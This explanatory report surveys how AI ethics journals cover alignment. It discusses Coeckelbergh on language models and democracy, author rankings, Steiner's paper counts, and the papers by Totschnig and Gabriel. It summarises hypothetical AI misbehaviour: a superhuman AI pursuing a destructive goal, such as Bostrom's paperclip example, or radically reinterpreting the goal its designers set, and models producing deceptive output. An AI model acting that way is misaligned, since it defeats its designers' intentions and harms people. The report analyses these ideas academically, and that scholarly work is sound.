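The study is weaker evidence for a retribution gap, since none of its questions were about whether anyone deserved punishment. It used a single story, and all three countries are rich democracies. The larger effect for pilots in Germany may be due to chance, because the difference between countries was not statistically significant.

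### Language models and democracy

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, describes five ways in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could damage public knowledge. The simplest is false output, either because a model makes a mistake or because a political campaign uses the model to deceive. People who accept false output without checking it lose some of their "epistemic agency", or control over their own beliefs, and cannot make informed political choices. Enough falsehood could also leave people unable to tell what is true at all, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarian rule depends on this confusion.

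A third danger is too much certainty. People who hear only their own group's views may stop listening to anyone else, which makes public deliberation pointless. They may also stop caring about truth. Coeckelbergh draws on "ChatGPT is bullshit", which argues that language models produce convincing text regardless of whether it is true. If citizens become equally indifferent to truth, the most persuasive demagogue wins. Finally, models learn from old texts and increasingly from one another's output, so even their true answers can be out of date. People in a democracy need to hear new complaints and preferences, including those that nobody has written down.

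Coeckelbergh proposes research and policy on truth-related rules for language models, regulation of the companies, independent journalism, and better political education. He acknowledges that most of these remedies are familiar.

How much these dangers matter depends partly on what one expects of democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought citizens' only role should be to choose which elite governs them, and on that view the loss of public deliberation matters much less. Coeckelbergh openly assumes a more demanding ideal. He has no data on how often any of the five things happens, so his essay is more useful as hypotheses than as evidence of harm. The worry about outdated answers is weaker for chatbots that search the web, though they would still miss what people have not put into words.

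### Author rankings

Floridi is first or second in each of the main author rankings. In Scopus, Tararina and colleagues give him the highest h-index, 16 from 26 papers, followed by Taddeo with 15 from 24. Floridi and Taddeo often write together, and a joint paper can raise both scores.

In Web of Science, X. X. Zhu is first with 21 papers, Floridi second with 16 and Taddeo eighth with 12. Zhu is presumably Xiao Xiang Zhu of the Technical University of Munich, who works on satellite data. Her lead probably has the same cause as the remote-sensing papers in the journal table. The rankings identify authors only by surname and initials. "Wang, Y.", third in Scopus with 63 papers, is probably several people, and the Web of Science list includes an "M, M." with 37 papers.

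Qiu and colleagues ranked authors by co-citation. Floridi is first with 479. Anna Jobin, who led a widely cited review of AI ethics guidelines, is second with 337. Morley has 191 and Coeckelbergh 184. Web of Science reference data include only a work's first author, which may be why Taddeo is not in the top twenty. Brent Mittelstadt, who has written with Floridi, appears under two forms of his name, with 164 and 97. A combined entry could put him third, depending on how many papers cite him under both.

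These rankings show that some of the most cited people in the field write for Science and Engineering Ethics, but their scores include work they published elsewhere.

### Shared authors and editors

The six journals share some of their AI ethics authors. Floridi and twelve co-authors published *AI4People* (2018), the source of the five principles in the grid, in Minds and Machines. He also wrote about the misuse of ethical principles for Philosophy & Technology, and Roberts led a paper on Chinese AI policy for AI & Society. Coeckelbergh wrote about robot rights for Ethics and Information Technology in 2010 and about epistemic agency for AI and Ethics in 2023. Van de Poel has published in Minds and Machines and, with Umbrello, in AI and Ethics. Savulescu's group also publishes there, according to dblp's *AI and Ethics, Volume 5*.

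Authors also cite work from several journals. Kneer and Christen cite at least four papers each from Science and Engineering Ethics and Ethics and Information Technology, three from Philosophy & Technology and one from AI & Society. The groups may be more separate than the journals. When Tararina and colleagues mapped co-authorship, Floridi scored zero in both databases on a measure of how often an author connects other authors in the network.

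Some of these authors are also editors. Delft philosophers have led both Science and Engineering Ethics and Ethics and Information Technology. Van de Poel and Neelke Doorn, both of Delft, edited a 2012 issue of Science and Engineering Ethics, *Moral Resposibilty in Technology and Engineering* (the spelling is Springer's). Floridi has edited Philosophy & Technology, and Taddeo has edited Minds and Machines.

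Such ties are common in small fields, and there is no evidence that any of these editors favoured colleagues. Establishing favouritism would require at least the acceptance rates for colleagues and for comparable outsiders. Floridi's group also sent two of its most influential papers to a journal that neither he nor Taddeo edited.

The overlap makes journal rankings harder to interpret, because a journal's average depends partly on where a few successful groups send their best work. Suppose two of the journal's 76 AI papers in Web of Science had 200 citations each, and their authors had chosen Philosophy & Technology instead. The average for Science and Engineering Ethics would fall from 20 to 15, although its other 74 papers would be the same. Its h-index could fall by no more than two, so it is a safer basis for comparison when authors move between journals this freely.

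## How much the journals publish on AI alignment

Alignment is a minor subject in all six journals. In the only available count, from 2022, Science and Engineering Ethics had two substantial alignment papers in about five years, while Minds and Machines and Ethics and Information Technology had six each. The count is old and was made by one reader, but newer evidence also suggests that many philosophers who work on alignment publish elsewhere.

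### Two surveys from 2022

In May 2022, Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, published *Reading the ethicists*, an informal review of AI papers in Science and Engineering Ethics. He read the journal's October 2020 special issue on AI and skimmed its later AI papers, more than 45 in all. The special issue's editorial lists six important topics, from data protection to whether AI could be conscious, and only one, how to build values into AI, is close to alignment.

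Several papers in the issue are about giving moral rules to present-day machines. Nallur reviewed ethics modules for systems such as medical advisers and autonomous weapons, most of which apply fixed rules or constraints. Dubljević applied his model of agent, deed and consequences to self-driving cars. In his example, a self-driving car stays in the way of a truck that a terrorist is driving towards a crowd, because moving would help a bad person and mean leaving its lane. Steiner thought Dubljević had confused how people make moral judgements with how a car ought to make decisions.

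Steiner found less on superhuman AI than he had expected. A fair number of papers mentioned it, but they cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom rather than one another, so there was little sign of a debate within the journal. He didn't know whether to blame the journal's culture, its editors, or fading interest after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought more highly of the work on governing present-day AI, which he considered relatively expert and influential. He recommended the comparison of European and American policy by Roberts and colleagues, and urged people who worry about advanced AI to work with researchers in this area.

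The next month he extended the search to five years of papers in all six journals. He skimmed the titles and some abstracts, and picked out about ten possible papers per journal per year. He then listed those that were relevant to alignment and did more than point out that the problem exists. The table shows his totals alongside the number of AI ethics papers that Tararina and colleagues found in each journal for 2020 to early 2025.

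| Journal | Steiner's alignment papers | AI ethics papers, 2020 to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minds and Machines | 6 | 34 |
| Ethics and Information Technology | 6 | 134 |
| AI and Ethics | 3 | – |
| Science and Engineering Ethics | 2 | 76 |
| Philosophy & Technology | 1 | 85 (Scopus) |
| AI & Society | 0 | 388 |

Steiner advised anyone with an alignment paper to try Minds and Machines first and Ethics and Information Technology second. He did not think alignment was yet a field in these journals, since most of the authors were new to the subject.

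### How far to trust the headcount

Steiner did not adjust for journal size. The last column allows a rough correction, although the two counts cover periods that overlap only from 2020 to 2022. Minds and Machines had one alignment paper for about every six AI ethics papers, Ethics and Information Technology one for every 22, and Science and Engineering Ethics one for every 38. The order stays the same with this correction, but Minds and Machines is well ahead.

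The numbers are also very small. If each of the eight papers had been equally likely to appear in *Ethics and Information Technology* or *Science and Engineering Ethics*, there would still be a 29% chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two.

A different reader could easily have produced different totals, because Steiner preferred authors he had never heard of and discarded most papers on whether machines can be moral agents, which he found dull. Four of the six entries on his list for Minds and Machines are about alignment. The other two are AI4People, which he considered ordinary AI ethics, and a paper about people who operate complicated machines. The single paper he listed from Philosophy & Technology is about explaining AI decisions to different audiences.

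The zero for AI & Society is the least reliable figure. In 2019 the journal published "The problem of superintelligence: Political, not technological" by Wolfhart Totschnig, whose later paper Steiner had reviewed a month earlier. Either Steiner missed the 2019 paper or it did not meet his standard.

When a reader of the first survey asked how prestigious Science and Engineering Ethics was, Steiner replied, "It's a C-tier journal." He cited its impact factor of 3.3. By his account, a journal with an impact factor of 1 is "trash", and everyone in the subfield reads one with 5.5. But he thought AI ethics had no B-tier journal, and he acknowledged that this one had standards and got citations.

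He also thought Ethics and Information Technology was slightly better cited. That was a reasonable reading of the impact factors, but Science and Engineering Ethics was well ahead in later Web of Science data for AI papers alone. He described the journal as a place for "random Joes with PhDs", but Floridi's group published two of its most influential papers there. Those papers are about design principles, so they don't contradict his view that the journal had little on alignment.

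### Totschnig on whether an AI would keep its goals

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) is the clearest alignment paper in the special issue. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous if it can handle traffic without human help, even though they chose its purpose. Totschnig discusses a stronger capacity he calls "full autonomy", the ability to decide one's own ultimate purpose.

Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that a rational AI would never change its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent it becomes. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves its current final goal, and changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it. Totschnig calls this "the finality argument".

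If the argument is right, the choice of an AI's first goal is crucial. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paper clips turns the entire universe into them. An AI whose goal was to serve humanity would do so forever.

Totschnig begins with two objections to the finality argument that he finds inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their life's purpose, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with competing drives and no real final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine one. The second is that making paper clips at any cost seems stupid, but that is a human judgement that an AI need not share.

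His own objection is that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Steve Petersen, an AI has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If the AI decides that a bent piece of wire is then no longer a paper clip, it has no reason to fill the universe with bent wire.

Totschnig argues that programmers could not avoid the problem by specifying an exact alloy and shape, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. If chemists in the 1700s had told a machine to collect phlogiston, the substance they believed burning things gave off, the same instructions would have led to different behaviour once the machine learned modern chemistry. It would have had to abandon the task or work out what the chemists would have wanted had they known better.

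Steiner accepted that an AI would revise its goals, but objected that Totschnig only assumes the revision would be radical. This is a serious gap, because many changes of theory make little practical difference. For example, the 1983 redefinition of the metre in terms of the speed of light did not change how carpenters worked.

Steiner's review leaves out Totschnig's second argument, that a general AI would understand that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and so would adopt only goals its own values supported. If this argument worked, it would allow for radical change, since the AI could reject its original goal outright. But an AI might understand why people want reasons for their goals without needing a reason for its own, much as a mother who learns that evolution explains her love for her children does not usually stop loving them.

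Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paper clip AI and the hope of a superhuman AI under human control are unfounded. His conclusion about the fear does not follow, even if he is right about everything else. If nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will reinterpret its goal, nobody can rule out an interpretation that is just as destructive.

The special issue includes a reply from computer science, Dennis's *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. It is about the gap between goals in the ordinary sense and the fixed, measurable quantity that programmers often use to represent them. Totschnig complains that other theorists imagine future AI as a version of today's machines, and he models it on human general intelligence instead. Segerdahl (2022), writing on a research ethics blog, had a more basic worry and wondered whether it made sense to look for the right human self-image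 to project onto AI at all.

### Gabriel on what AI should be aligned with

Totschnig doubts that an AI would keep the goal its designers chose. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks which goal designers should choose. Minds and Machines published the paper online in October 2020, the same month as the special issue. Gabriel works at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and his paper draws much more on how engineers train AI systems than Totschnig's does.

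Gabriel first claims that the technical and moral sides of alignment are connected, because the training method may limit which values a machine can be given. If so, researchers may not be able to work out how to put values into a machine first and choose the values later, as some hope. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get as much numerical reward as it can. This resembles utilitarianism, which also calls for maximising a total. It is less obvious how to train such a system to respect rights, which forbid some actions even when they would increase the total.

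A system could instead learn values from examples of human behaviour, but its designers would still have to decide whose behaviour to use.

His second claim is that researchers use "alignment" for several different aims. He compares six.

| The AI follows a person's... | Meaning | A problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It does what the person tells it to do | Taken literally, instructions can have absurd results, as when King Midas turned everything he touched to gold |
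| Expressed intentions | It does what the person means | The person may be misinformed or want to hurt someone |
| Revealed preferences | It does what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Addicts choose things that harm them, and people used to deprivation may want too little |
| Informed preferences | It does what the person would want if rational and well informed | A rational, well-informed person can still have cruel aims |
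| Interests | It does what is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society sees it | People disagree about morality, and about who should decide |

Gabriel prefers aligning AI with moral principles, because they can combine the other options. For example, a principle could let people direct an AI as they wish unless this would harm someone else.

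Third, he claims that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than the one true morality. He considers three ways to find them: looking for beliefs that cultures already share, such as support for human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society; and combining people's views through voting or similar methods.

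The two papers would be useful to different readers. An engineer could use Gabriel's six options to spot an ambiguity in a project's aims, whereas Totschnig writes about a kind of AI that he does not claim anyone could build yet. But Gabriel's approach depends on a very capable system continuing to interpret its principles roughly as people do, which Totschnig disputes.

### Alignment papers in 2025 and 2026

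The word "alignment" has become more common in AI ethics since Steiner's surveys, and its meaning has broadened. *Desired behaviors*, a 2025 history of the idea, traces its spread from a set of principles issued in 2017 to the training of language models. By 2022 OpenAI researchers were applying the word to models that produced made-up information or failed to follow a user's instructions. The book review *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup, 2026) calls value alignment an influential concept across AI ethics. A new count of papers would therefore probably be higher, but many of them would be about chatbots rather than superhuman AI.

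AI & Society, which scored zero in 2022, published *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* in 2025. The paper criticises three ways of giving AI moral judgement: crowdsourcing, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training on a written set of principles. Its objection is that someone who reasonably disagrees with the resulting judgements has no good reason to accept them. So Gabriel's problem of fairness is still open, although developers now have working methods that can be debated.

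Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) published a much more sceptical paper in AI and Ethics. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They would prefer researchers to study how companies and institutions use AI now. Because they searched only Scopus and Web of Science, they probably missed papers in AI and Ethics itself.

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini published a four-page piece, "Is Alignment Unsafe?", in Philosophy & Technology in 2024. Science and Engineering Ethics has no obvious recent equivalent. Its first article of 2026, on whether a smarter ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian, comes close, because researchers need to know a model's moral views before they can judge its alignment. None of the first three papers of 2026 in Minds and Machines is about alignment, so that journal may have lost its lead.

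Philosophical Studies, a general philosophy journal, now seems more important for alignment work than any of the six journals. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) advertised a special edition of it on AI safety, edited by Kirk-Giannini and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024), on whether moral rules would make AI safer, is in the journal's 2025 volume. Gabriel now publishes there too. His 2025 paper with Geoff Keeling, in the same volume, treats alignment as a matter of dealing fairly with people's competing claims, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites it.

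Philosophers also have a new specialist journal, *Philosophy of AI*, whose first volume opens with a paper on the ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. The journal is free to read and charges authors nothing, according to Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”*. *Science and Engineering Ethics* can combine the two only through waivers and institutional agreements.

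A larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), mapped 3,550 papers, 1,770 on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. It has no results for the six journals because all its ethics papers came from two conferences, AIES and FAccT. The safety papers came from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often discuss their newest work in preprints and blog posts, which helps to explain why so little of that work reaches ethics journals.

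In their results, the ethics papers were mostly about discrimination and related harms, while the safety papers were most often about badly specified or poorly understood systems. Some ethics papers dealt with AI that encodes the wrong human values, which is an alignment problem under another name. The language of the two sets has also become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers now read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this similarity may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write.

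Any new count of the journals' papers would also depend on what it included. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition that covers all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that standard, much of what Science and Engineering Ethics publishes on AI is safety research, including its papers on bias and self-driving cars, though very little of it is about alignment.
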